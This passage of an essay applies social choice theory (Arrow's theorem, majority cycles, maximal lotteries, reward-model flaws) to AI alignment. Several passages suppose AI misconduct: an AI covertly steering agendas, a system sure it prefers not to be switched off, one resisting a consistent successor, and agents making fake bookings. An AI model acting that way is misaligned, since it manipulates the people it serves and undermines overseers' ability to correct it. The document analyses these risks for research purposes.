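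He argues that cycles challenge the principle even if they are rare, just as the trolley problem challenges a moral theory even though runaway trolleys are rare. Cases with cycles differ from ordinary elections only in how people disagree, and democracy exists to handle disagreement, so a defender would struggle to justify excluding them from the principle. A large electorate also contains at least a few people who hold almost any given ranking of the candidates, and discussion could in principle increase their numbers until a cycle appeared.

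Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we say that the people prefer one candidate to another only when at least three quarters of them do. With four candidates and four equal groups of voters, the rankings could be A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C. Three quarters then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so every candidate is again worse than another. For any required share s below 1, a cycle is possible once there are at least 1/(1 − s) candidates.

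Borda's method does escape, since it always ranks some option at least as high as all others. Ingham objects that it makes the popular preference between A and B depend on what people think of C, which doesn't fit what we normally mean by saying that the people prefer A to B. This is a better defense of IIA than most, because it concerns the meaning of a phrase and not the design of a voting rule. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the popular will depends on more than rankings, for example on how strongly people feel.

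Ingham's argument would count against anyone who defined an aligned AI as one that always does what humanity as a whole prefers. It doesn't show that such an AI would fail among the people who actually exist, and Ingham accepts that the frequency of cycles matters to practical problems like instability. The argument also doesn't affect the proves-too-much reply, which assumes that democracy serves people's interests but not that a popular will exists.

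### Decisions that need reasons

Patty and Penn think that both Riker and Mackie ask too little of democracy. Riker holds that democracy lets people remove bad rulers but gives no special standing to the decisions it produces. Mackie holds that there is nearly always a best option and that many voting methods will find it, which would make democracy easy. Patty and Penn argue that democratic decisions are difficult and important because there may be no best option.

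If a group chooses one option when a majority prefers another, it can't justify the choice as what the people want. Patty and Penn conclude that the group must give reasons for choosing that option and for rejecting the one that would have beaten it. In the running example, a committee that chose B would owe an explanation to the 55 percent who prefer A. It could answer that every option loses to another, and that B loses by the smallest margin. B loses to A by 10 points, while A loses to C by 40 and C loses to B by 50.

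However, a committee might choose first and look for a reason afterwards. If it had wanted A, it could have pointed out that A wins an instant runoff. Easterbrook had a similar worry about the Supreme Court's conflicting precedents. Reasons constrain a group more if it has to apply them again when they favor a different side.

A developer could face the same demand. If its reward model ranks B first, as the standard method would here, the majority who prefer A to B could reasonably ask why B's higher average should outweigh their preference.

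## Which premises of the argument can be rejected?

The proves-too-much reply does not show which premise of the impossibility argument is false. It could be premise 1, that serving humanity requires one social ordering of its values, or premise 2, that this ordering must come from people's rankings by a rule that meets Arrow's conditions. Premise 2 contains several assumptions that someone could deny separately, such as that the rule uses only rankings and that it involves no randomness. Each denial avoids the theorem but has drawbacks, which may be different for a parliament and for an AI.

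### Does a society have to be rational?

Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, attacked premise 1 by denying that a society has to be rational in the way a person is. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems confused, but each bloc in the running example has a consistent ranking. The cycle appears only when we treat the majorities as if they were one person. Cafe Hayek quotes Buchanan as writing that voting and the market rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility".

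He developed the point with Gordon Tullock in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They treated the individual participant as the only real decision-maker. They thought that measuring a group's choices against a goal of its own made sense only on an "organic conception" of the group, which treats it as something like a living thing.

Even if we can fairly expect an AI to be consistent because it is a single decision-maker, humanity doesn't have to be consistent too. A city manager can follow a coherent plan while serving a council whose majorities cycle, and nobody would infer that the council also has a coherent plan. Similarly, a standard reward model ranks the outputs in the running example although the people who compared them have no majority ranking. Premise 1 requires the ordering to stand for humanity's values, and Buchanan's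 objection applies to that requirement even if the AI needs an ordering to act.

His objection doesn't remove the practical problem Arrow raised in reply, that without an ordering the result may depend on how it is reached. An AI could easily have this problem. If it had too many outputs to compare at once, it might compare them in batches and then compare the winners. If it followed the majority each time, its final choice in the running example would depend on the batches, just as a committee's depends on the order of its votes, and whoever chose the batches would be an agenda setter, perhaps without knowing it.

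Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, gives a different argument against premise 1. He traces Arrow's result chiefly to two requirements. Independence means that a choice doesn't depend on preferences about unavailable options. Fixity means that the same social preference relation determines every choice, whatever options are available. Gibbard thinks Arrow's argument for independence undermines fixity. If people's views about C should count only when C is available, it is unclear why society's comparison of A with B should be the same whether or not C is available.

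A Borda count that includes only the available options satisfies independence but not fixity. A town could reasonably choose a mayor this way, though anyone who can add or remove a candidate may be able to change the winner.

### The cost of acting only on agreement

Another way to reject premise 1 is to let an AI act only where people largely agree, as Korinek and Balwit propose. We would presumably still want the AI's strict preferences to be transitive, so that it doesn't go round in circles. Frederic Schick had suggested avoiding Arrow's theorem by keeping this requirement but allowing society's ties to be intransitive. Gibbard's oligarchy theorem, in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), shows that some fixed group then decides whenever its members agree, and any member can force a tie. Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any single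 deputy in the old Polish parliament to block legislation.

To see why, suppose in the running example that any group of at least 70 percent can decide any question. The 30 percent and 45 percent blocs both prefer B to C, so society ranks B above C. The 45 percent and 25 percent blocs both prefer C to A, so society ranks C above A. Society's strict preferences must be transitive, so it must also rank B above A. But only the 45 percent bloc prefers B to A. By IIA and the spreading step in the proof of Arrow's theorem, that bloc can decide every question alone.

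By the same reasoning, if two groups can each decide every question, so can the people who belong to both. If the rule also treats everyone equally, only the whole population can decide anything, and a single dissenter produces a tie. To see why, suppose that everyone except one person could decide. By equal treatment, it wouldn't matter which person was left out, so everyone except two people could decide, then everyone except three, and so on until a group with no members could overrule everybody, which weak Pareto forbids. Leaving disputed pairs unranked, instead of calling them ties, also leads to oligarchies.

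An AI that needed all eight billion people to agree would probably never act, since a few people would even welcome human extinction. Korinek and Balwit ask only for near-universal agreement, which is more practical but no longer guarantees transitivity. If the threshold is 99 percent, a cycle is possible with 100 options. An AI may well have more than 100 options, but a cycle would also require a very unusual pattern of preferences. This risk seems small enough to accept if it allows the AI to act.

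Such an AI still needs a way to choose when people disagree. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* considers giving machines partially ordered objectives, and lists what a machine could do when its objective doesn't rank the options. It could do nothing, ask a human supervisor, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, or treat the options as equally good. A very capable system could also do research to decide between them. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. For instance, if a hospital's system has one bed to allocate and two patients who need it, doing nothing leaves both without the bed.

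Eckersley also proved that a partial ordering can't resolve a majority cycle by leaving just one comparison open. If an AI follows the majority in ranking A above B and B above C, transitivity requires it to rank A above C, so it can't leave A and C unranked. It has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open, so it can follow the majority on only one. The obvious choice is B over C, which has 75 percent support.

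Alternatively, an AI could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking of A, B and C contradicts at least one of the three majorities. The chances of contradicting each majority therefore add up to at least 100 percent, so at least one of them is a third or more. For a cycle of n options, the minimum is 1/n.

Eckersley advises against complete orderings in high-stakes systems. He conjectures that powerful systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof and relies mainly on a comparison with totalitarian politics, to which he thinks moral certainty has often contributed. The conjecture about uncertain systems seems doubtful, because a system could be unsure about most things and still be sure that it prefers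 not to be switched off.

### Counting how much people care

Premise 2 allows the rule to use only people's rankings. If it could also use how strongly people feel, and compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, the impossibility would disappear. Suppose each person in the running example rates the options from 0 to 10:

| Bloc | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
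| 25% | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total for 100 people | 525 | 720 | 655 |

Adding up the ratings gives the social ordering B, C, A. Now suppose the 45 percent bloc doesn't mind A very much and rates it 8 instead of 0. Everyone's ranking stays the same, but A's total rises to 885 and A comes first. Any rule that Arrow's theorem covers would have to produce the same ordering in both cases.

Sums of this kind meet Arrow's conditions once we restate those conditions for ratings. Totals are numbers, so ranking options by their totals can't produce a cycle. If everyone rates A above B, A has the higher total, and no single person always prevails. The comparison of A with B depends only on people's ratings of A and B.

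But the totals mean something only if one person's point is worth the same as another's. If we multiply the 25 percent bloc's ratings by four, the totals become 1,200 for A, 720 for B and 1,405 for C, so C wins. Observing how people choose between gambles wouldn't tell us which set of ratings is right. It could show that someone in the 30 percent bloc cares nine times as much about the difference between B and C as about the difference between A and B, but not how much that person cares compared with somebody else. This is why Sen found that measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough without comparisons between people.

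One could try to avoid the comparison by giving everyone the same range, with 10 for their favorite option and 0 for their least favorite, but this method violates IIA. The ratings in the table already have this form, and B is ahead of A. If C becomes unavailable, we have to stretch everyone's ratings so that they run from 0 to 10 again. A then gets 550 points and B gets 450, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

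A version of this problem came up in discussion of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that CEV can't escape Arrow's theorem by using strengths of preference. It relied on a 1977 paper in which Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended the theorem to such preferences, with a continuity condition added. Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if we just added people's utilities. Other commenters answered that the 1977 result doesn't cover this, because Kalai and Schmeidler assumed that each person's utility has no fixed scale.

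The commenters also warned that if utilities are simply added up, a "utility monster", someone who gains far more utility than others from the same resources, could end up with almost everything. One commenter pointed out that people would have an incentive to become utility monsters, much as they have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes. Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend, but this again chooses the scale rather than discovering it.

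John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that society's preferences meet the usual conditions for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and giving someone four times the weight has the same effect as multiplying their ratings by four. Because the theorem assumes that society has rational preferences, which Buchanan denied, it helps someone who accepts premise 1 and wants to reject premise 2.

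Arrow excluded comparisons of utility between people because he regarded a person's utility as "a psychic magnitude in his mind" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He was right that we have no instrument for making them, but people make rough comparisons constantly. Few would hesitate to say that losing a leg is worse for one person than missing a train is for another. Close cases are hard, but a method that handled only the obvious ones would still avoid many bad decisions.

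Verbal grades may be easier to compare than utilities. Suppose voters grade each option excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and society ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow described such voting as a possibility "not included in my theorem". The method works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ without limit, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

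Eckersley suggested that two of the constraints behind Arrow's theorem "may not apply to AI systems", namely that one person's preferences can't be compared with another's and that voters need incentives to be honest. Arrow assumed the first but not the second, which relates to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem on strategic voting. Eckersley didn't explain why an AI could compare people's preferences if nobody else can. An AI might have much more evidence about people's lives, but it would still need a common scale for comparing their preferences.

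Institutions already use such scales, as Eckersley's own examples show. Britain's National Health Service compares treatments by the years of life they save, adjusted for quality. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts a value on a statistical life, based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. So this way of rejecting premise 2 isn't specific to AI.

It also doesn't solve the problem that worried Eckersley more, which comes from theorems about populations of different sizes. Adding up wellbeing favors 200 million people with a wellbeing of 1 each over one million people with 100 each, which many find repugnant. Averaging avoids that result, but it can imply that adding a few tortured people is better than adding many happy people who are slightly less happy than those already alive. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has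 at least one implication roughly like these. These theorems apply to any government or AI whose decisions influence who will exist.

### Alignment as a sum of effects

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, a paper from August 2026, shows what adding utilities would involve for an actual AI. It considers only weighted sums, citing Harsanyi's theorem as the reason. It summarizes a model by its impact, a list of numbers describing how the model's choices differ on average from random ones.

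Suppose that answers differ only in brevity and caution. One user values each unit of brevity at 2 and each unit of caution at −1, while another values them at −1 and 3. If a model's impact is to provide 0.3 more units of brevity and 0.2 more units of caution than random choice, the first user gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the second gains −1 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.3. The designer looks for the feasible impact with the highest weighted total of users' gains. Because each user's gain is linear in the impact, the designer can also add floors, such as a rule that nobody may be worse off than under random choice.

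The researchers tested these floors using preferences they estimated for 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Maximizing total welfare and ordinary RLHF each left some of these people worse off than random choice would. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because of a small number of people who needed the protection.

The method depends on assumptions that could fail. If the chosen features omit something people care about, the guarantees don't cover it. The model also infers strength of preference from how reliably someone chooses. Its formula treats a person who picks one answer over another nine times in ten as having a preference more than five times as strong as a person who picks it six times in ten. But a distracted labeler may choose unreliably and still care a great deal. The method therefore relies on a statistical assumption to make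 the comparison between people that Arrow excluded.

The paper acknowledges that the weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, and it leaves open who that should be. It adds that RLHF already sets weights implicitly through the choice of labelers. If a designer writes the weights down, people can at least dispute them.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that return a definite ranking. A rule could instead return a lottery, which assigns each option a probability. The simplest is a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants. In the running example, it has a 30 percent chance of choosing A, a 45 percent chance of choosing B and a 25 percent chance of choosing C. Nobody can gain by lying, since a person's stated preferences matter only if that person is picked. But as the August 2026 paper shows, the result can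 be far worse than the best available. If a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, the group will probably lose.

Germain Kreweras proposed a more sophisticated lottery, the maximal lottery, in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. It uses majority margins. In the running example, A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 40. A lottery's expected margin against an option is the average of its options' margins against that option, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin is never negative against any option or other lottery. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses this definition to rank AI agents.

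The maximal lottery here picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its expected margin against A is 40c − 10b, because C beats A by 40 and B loses to A by 10. Its expected margin against B is 10a − 50c. Setting both to zero gives b = 4c and a = 5c. The probabilities add up to 100 percent, so A gets 50 percent, B 40 percent and C 10 percent.

| Rival option | Expected margin of the lottery |
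|---|---|
| A | 40% × (−10) + 10% × 40 = −4 + 4 = 0 |
| B | 50% × 10 + 10% × (−50) = 5 − 5 = 0 |
| C | 50% × (−40) + 40% × 50 = −20 + 20 = 0 |

Even when every option loses to another, no option beats the maximal lottery on average. If one option beats all the others, the lottery picks it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) therefore calls maximal lotteries "probabilistic Condorcet winners".

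*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies the idea to language models. In one experiment, people's preferences over three colors formed a cycle, and the trained model returned each color about a third of the time. The paper also cites a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system that satisfies Arrow's axioms, though the axioms have to be adapted to lotteries. The majorities in the running example still cycle, and the maximal lottery doesn't turn them into a social ordering. It provides an unbeaten choice even though each single option loses to another. Someone who adopts it therefore gives up premise 1 as well as the assumption that the rule leaves nothing to chance.

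Whether a lottery is acceptable depends a lot on the decision. If a chatbot uses one to answer a disputed question, then out of a thousand people who ask, about 500 might get answer A, 400 might get B and 100 might get C. As Halpern notes, a target like this records the disagreement instead of hiding it. No single answer decides the matter for everyone, and a dissatisfied user can ask again.

A single irreversible decision is different because there is only one draw. If A, B and C are climate policies, there is a 10 percent chance of a policy that 75 percent of people like less than B. The 30 percent who rank C last may consider it catastrophic, but the lottery can't account for this because it uses only rankings. It does give no chance to an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. For high stakes we would probably want stronger protection, such as first removing any option that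 would severely harm someone. That requires information about strength of preference, which the lottery was supposed to do without.

People also have to accept the result. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a warning that "public opinion must first be consulted, and perhaps educated" before anyone uses maximal lotteries in practice. Societies use lotteries to pick jurors and allocate school places, where people have roughly equal claims, but a lottery between policies is harder to defend to the losers. Patty and Penn ask a group to give reasons for its choice, and a lottery gives people a reason to trust the procedure but not a reason to adopt the policy it selects.

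### Using social choice theory to design AI

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) treat Arrow's theorem as a starting point for design. They take the general lesson of later work to be that a rule based on rankings must weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Weakening IIA makes many methods available, and the task is then to choose among them.

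They also show that some familiar problems with voting may be worse for AI. Suppose 52 percent of a group prefers a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality voting with 48 percent. Restaurants rarely appear on a list twice, but a chatbot can easily generate two nearly identical answers. Borda's method, which standard RLHF resembles, is badly vulnerable to such duplicates, while maximal lotteries are not, which is a real advantage for a chatbot.

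Ratings create a different problem, because people can exaggerate. If two evaluators rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly rates it 3, the average is 5. The third evaluator can lower the average to 4, closer to their real rating, by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. A designer who wants to count strength of preference may therefore have to choose between using all the information in the ratings and giving people a reason to report it honestly.

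Conitzer and colleagues suggest several changes to training. In one, a jury of people would rank the same outputs, and an explicit voting rule would combine their rankings before anyone fits a reward model. In another, a model would predict how a representative sample of people would rate each possible answer, and the system would return the winner of a simulated vote. These proposals make the voting rule a deliberate choice that outsiders could examine, as Mishra recommended. They don't establish whose preferences should count, and Conitzer and colleagues call for more research on that question.

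### Which of these escapes can an AI use?

Institutions and AI can both give up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Clubs that use a Borda count and developers who use standard RLHF already do. Giving it up may do more harm in AI because of near-duplicate outputs, but better aggregation rules can reduce that harm.

Governments and AI developers can also compare how much people care. A health service does this when it decides which treatments to fund, and the August 2026 paper shows how an AI could do it. Neither has a scale for this that everyone accepts. A government may have an advantage, since voters can at least demand that it defend how it weights people's preferences, while a developer's weighting may be hidden in its choice of labelers.

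Lotteries may suit AI better than they suit parliaments, because language models already generate text partly at random and answer the same questions many times. People would object much more strongly to a parliament that chose its budget by lottery.

The range of preferences can also be restricted in both democracy and AI alignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence from 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked. Citizens can deliberate before a vote, and labelers could do the same before they compare outputs.

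Of the possible escapes, only doing without a social ordering looks easier for institutions than for AI, because an AI trained against a reward model works from a score for every output. Those scores form an ordering whether or not humanity has one. This doesn't rescue premise 1, because the AI's ordering can be useful without representing humanity's values. But the AI will act on that ordering, even where the scores reflect the choice of rule more than anything people agree on. A defender of the impossibility argument could therefore claim that such arbitrary rankings are more dangerous in an optimizer than in a parliament.

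## Does an AI optimizer exploit inconsistent preferences more than institutions do?

Someone could accept that governments don't need a social ordering to serve people and still expect an AI to do worse. An optimizer searches far more options than a parliament does, so it might find and exploit inconsistencies in people's preferences that human institutions rarely come across.

"Exploit" can mean several things. If an AI adopted a majority cycle as its own preferences, someone else could exploit the AI by leading it round the cycle at a loss. An AI could also set the agenda for people whose majority preferences cycle, and steer them to the result it wants. Or it could pursue an imperfect summary of people's preferences so hard that the imperfections do serious damage. An AI might be worse than a parliament in one of these ways and better in another.

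### Leading an AI round a cycle

If an AI adopted the majority preferences of the running example, it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, it would pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It would then have A again and be three fees poorer. Philosophers call this cycle of trades a money pump.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, asked when a reward model can represent majority preferences. They required only that an output score higher than another if a majority prefers it. They proved that, if no comparison is tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. In the running example, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. When there is no cycle,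 we can rank the outputs from most to least preferred and assign scores in that order.

A cycle of any length also contains a cycle of three. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D do. So we only need to check groups of three to know whether there is a cycle. There are 120 such groups among 10 outputs and 161,700 among 100.

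Liu and colleagues estimate that, with three outputs, about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. For more outputs, they assume that at least three labelers each draw a ranking at random. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where n is the number of outputs and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it quickly approaches certainty as n grows. The result also holds under the Luce model, which lets some outputs be more popular than others by giving each a weight within fixed bounds. Each labeler ranks the outputs from first to last, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight.

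These results describe panels of labelers more than they describe humanity. Suppose outputs A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1 in the Luce model. In the population as a whole, 60 percent prefer A to B, 67 percent prefer B to C and 75 percent prefer A to C, so there is no cycle. But if we pick three labelers at random, their majorities form a cycle about one time in 30. Whenever the weights differ, cycles in this model arise because the panel is small, and for any fixed set of outputs they would disappear with enough labelers. If the weights are equal, the population is evenly divided on every pair of outputs, which is hard to believe when one output is helpful and another is gibberish.

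As in elections, one output may still beat all the others despite a cycle among the rest. But under Liu and colleagues' model, such a winner also becomes unlikely as the number of outputs, n, grows. Its probability falls roughly as 1/√n with three labelers and almost as fast as 1/n with a large panel.

A trained AI that follows a reward model accepts a swap only if the score goes up, so it can never return to where it started. In the running example, it would pay to swap A for C and C for B, but it would refuse to swap B for A, because B has the highest score. The cycle in majority preferences means that the reward model goes against some majority, but it doesn't make the AI inconsistent.

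Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF can't fully represent people's preferences. They favor Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward a maximal lottery instead of a single top score.

### What a single score gets wrong

Since a reward model's score is transitive, the model must violate at least one of Arrow's other conditions. The standard reward model resembles Borda's method, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Worse, some reward models violate the Pareto condition by scoring one output above another that everyone prefers.

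Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can violate the Pareto condition even when training works perfectly. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why and look for a remedy. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Each output has a list of numerical features, and each principle scores outputs by a weighted sum of those features. In the basic case, the reward model does the same. In this setup, a Pareto violation means that an answer could earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

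A version of their simplest example needs only one voter. Suppose the voter weights the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1, and the reward model's weights have a fixed overall size.

| Output | First feature | Second feature | Voter's score | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | About 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | About −0.01 |

The voter prefers Z to Y, but the reward model ranks Y above Z. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which has far more of the first feature than the others. Training therefore puts almost all the weight on that feature to get those two comparisons clearly right. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely increases the training loss. Disagreement among several voters can have much the same effect as fixing the size of the weights.

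This doesn't contradict the resemblance to Borda's method, which never violates the Pareto condition. The resemblance holds when the reward model can give each output any score, and here the weighted sum restricts the possible scores. The failure also has little to do with Arrow's theorem, since it can affect a single voter whose preferences are consistent.

A more flexible reward model isn't guaranteed to help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a simple neural network of fixed width with bounded parameters. Changing the data helps more. If the compared outputs differ by equal amounts and in every direction equally often, a linear reward model satisfies the Pareto condition under some further assumptions, though it may still fail to reproduce the majority's ordering when there is one. These proofs don't show how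 often such failures happen in practice.

### Would it matter if an AI could be pumped?

Not every AI has to follow a single trained score, so a future system might still have cyclic preferences. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument that highly capable AI will have consistent preferences, because developers will work hard to make AI competent and being open to money pumps makes a system less competent.

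Bales doubts this, partly because of human institutions. Company boards often decide by majority vote, so a board of three directors can easily have cyclical preferences. In a democracy, one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Companies and countries both face strong competition, yet many have kept these procedures. Bales infers that the risk of exploitation does them little harm or that the procedures have benefits that outweigh it.

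Bales gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. A money pump works only if somebody knows the AI's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and can supply what it would accept in trade. Anyone that determined could probably use fraud or threats instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Making a system fully consistent may also take too much computation, and developers could use the effort to improve something else, such as its understanding of finance. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may also prefer not to have a consistent successor, because the successor would have to drop one of those preferences and might then spend resources acting against it. He therefore expects competition to push AI towards consistency, especially in situations it often faces, without making it completely consistent.

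This supports the proves-too-much reply well, because a board with cyclic preferences can still run a company. The comparison is weaker for an AI that trades on its own. A board might consider a few major proposals a month, while an automated trader could accept thousands of small losing swaps before anyone noticed. Bales acknowledges that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find the AI easier to exploit than a human. These are reasons to expect the AI to lose money, but they don't explain why people's inconsistent preferences would make it dangerous to those people.

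### Setting the agenda

An AI could also be the one offering the choices. In a majority cycle of three options, the one that enters the voting last wins, so the order of votes decides the result in the running example:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 55–45 | C beats A, 70–30 | C |
| B beats C, 75–25 | A beats B, 55–45 | A |
| C beats A, 70–30 | B beats C, 75–25 | B |

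An agenda setter who knows these preferences can get any of the three results without breaking a rule or telling a lie.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other if every policy loses to some alternative, as is usual when there are two or more issues. He treated each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, and assumed that each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal point. Norman Schofield extended the result to a wider class of preferences in 1978.

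The final policy can be one that everyone thinks is worse than the original. Suppose three districts share a budget, and each district's representative cares only about that district's share.

| Proposal | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current budget | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second change | 0 | 46 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
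| Third change | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 3 |

Each change wins by two votes to one, but after three votes every district has almost nothing. The chain of votes works as it does in McKelvey's theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because these representatives don't judge policies by distance from an ideal point.

Human agenda setters rarely manage anything like this, partly because they often don't know what people want. Scholars still disagree, for example, about what members of the House wanted when they voted on the Powell amendment in 1956. A legislature also has time for only so many votes, and its members may become suspicious of a long series of strange proposals.

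If the result of every pairwise majority vote is known, it takes little computation to find which options can be made to win by changing the order of votes. An option can win under some order if a chain of victories leads from it to each of the others. For 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairwise results, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. Other forms of manipulation are harder to compute. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that under the single transferable vote, it is NP-hard to work out whether a voter can gain by lying. Nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case, and a more capable AI wouldn't necessarily have one. But the proof concerns the hardest cases. With five candidates there are only 120 complete rankings, and a voter who knew the other ballots could try them all.

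Of the limits on exploiting voting cycles, AI probably weakens ignorance the most. An agenda setter could use simulated votes, which Conitzer and colleagues proposed for choosing a chatbot's answers, to predict which proposals would pass and decide what order to put them in. AI could also draft thousands of proposals and test them in the same way. It couldn't make a real parliament vote any faster, and it wouldn't have the authority to decide what the parliament votes on. Someone who already had that authority could use AI to exploit it much more effectively, but the cycles would still be in a human institution's votes.

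An AI may influence one agenda without anyone's help, because labelers in RLHF often compare outputs that the model itself produced. Suppose the model in the running example produces nine near-identical versions of B, one of A and one of C. Labelers compare every pair equally often and split evenly between any two versions of B. Each version of B wins 50 percent of comparisons against the other eight, 45 percent against A and 75 percent against C, for an average of 52 percent. A wins 55 percent against each version of B and 30 percent against C, for an average of 52.5 percent. A now has the highest score, although no labeler's preferences have changed.

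Copies in the training data can distort how an AI adds up people's preferences, even if the model has no intent to exploit them. A parliament would probably notice nine copies of the same bill. Developers can prevent the distortion by reweighting the data, as Procaccia and colleagues showed in work cited by Hollender and Kraiczy.

### Manipulating the values an AI follows

People could also manipulate an AI that follows society's values. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts the methods by whether they change whose values count, how the AI measures them, or how it combines them. Designers might count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or do something like gerrymandering when they combine the answers. Once the system is running, outsiders might kill their rivals or forcibly assimilate them. In Baum's most extreme case, one country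 builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills the first country's population so that the AI will follow the second country's values.

A designer could also manipulate the result without doing anything obviously wrong. Baum points out that there are several defensible ways to combine values, so a designer can pick the one that gives the result they want and defend it on principle.

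Most of Baum's examples of manipulation come from human politics, including voter suppression, gerrymandering and genocide, so they don't show that AI is easier to manipulate than a democracy. One example has no close human equivalent. If AI systems counted as members of society, someone could copy a system many times and outvote everybody else. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to distinguish good manipulation, such as moral education, from bad. They can't take that standard from society's combined values, because manipulation changes those values.

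### Voters and rivals adapt

One reply is that people learn. In the budget example, the representatives of districts 1 and 2 would accept the first change, which gives each of them 45. But they would vote against the second change if they knew it would lead to the third. They would then avoid ending up with almost nothing, though district 3 would still get no money.

Foresight helps voters less in the running example. Suppose the agenda is A against B, with the winner facing C. Voters who look ahead know that A would lose to C and that B would beat C, so the first vote is really a choice between B and C, which B wins by 75 to 25. The agenda setter wanted C and gets B. But an agenda setter who expects this can put B against C first, with the winner facing A. B would lose to A and C would beat A, so the first vote is really between A and C, and C wins. Even when voters look ahead, the agenda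 setter can get any of the three results by changing the order of the votes.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that others adapt. It calls optimization by a single system "self-undermining", because the more aggressively the system exploits a pattern in people's behavior, the more reason they have to change it. Job applicants rewrite their résumés when employers start to screen them automatically, and regulators have repeatedly changed the rules in response to algorithmic trading. An AI that manipulated a committee's agenda would similarly give the members a reason to change how they set it.

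Trivedi and colleagues recognize that adaptation can go badly. They imagine reservation systems that make fake restaurant bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables and hundreds of people unable to eat. Adaptation may also be too slow, because developers can change an AI system in days, while new laws and habits may take months or years. So adaptation is a good reply when an AI repeatedly exploits the same pattern, but a poor one when manipulating a single vote is enough.

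### Pushing an imperfect score to extremes

The worry about optimizers that researchers have studied most concerns incomplete objectives, not cyclic preferences. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an early mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a person cares about several things but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one thing eventually means having less of another.

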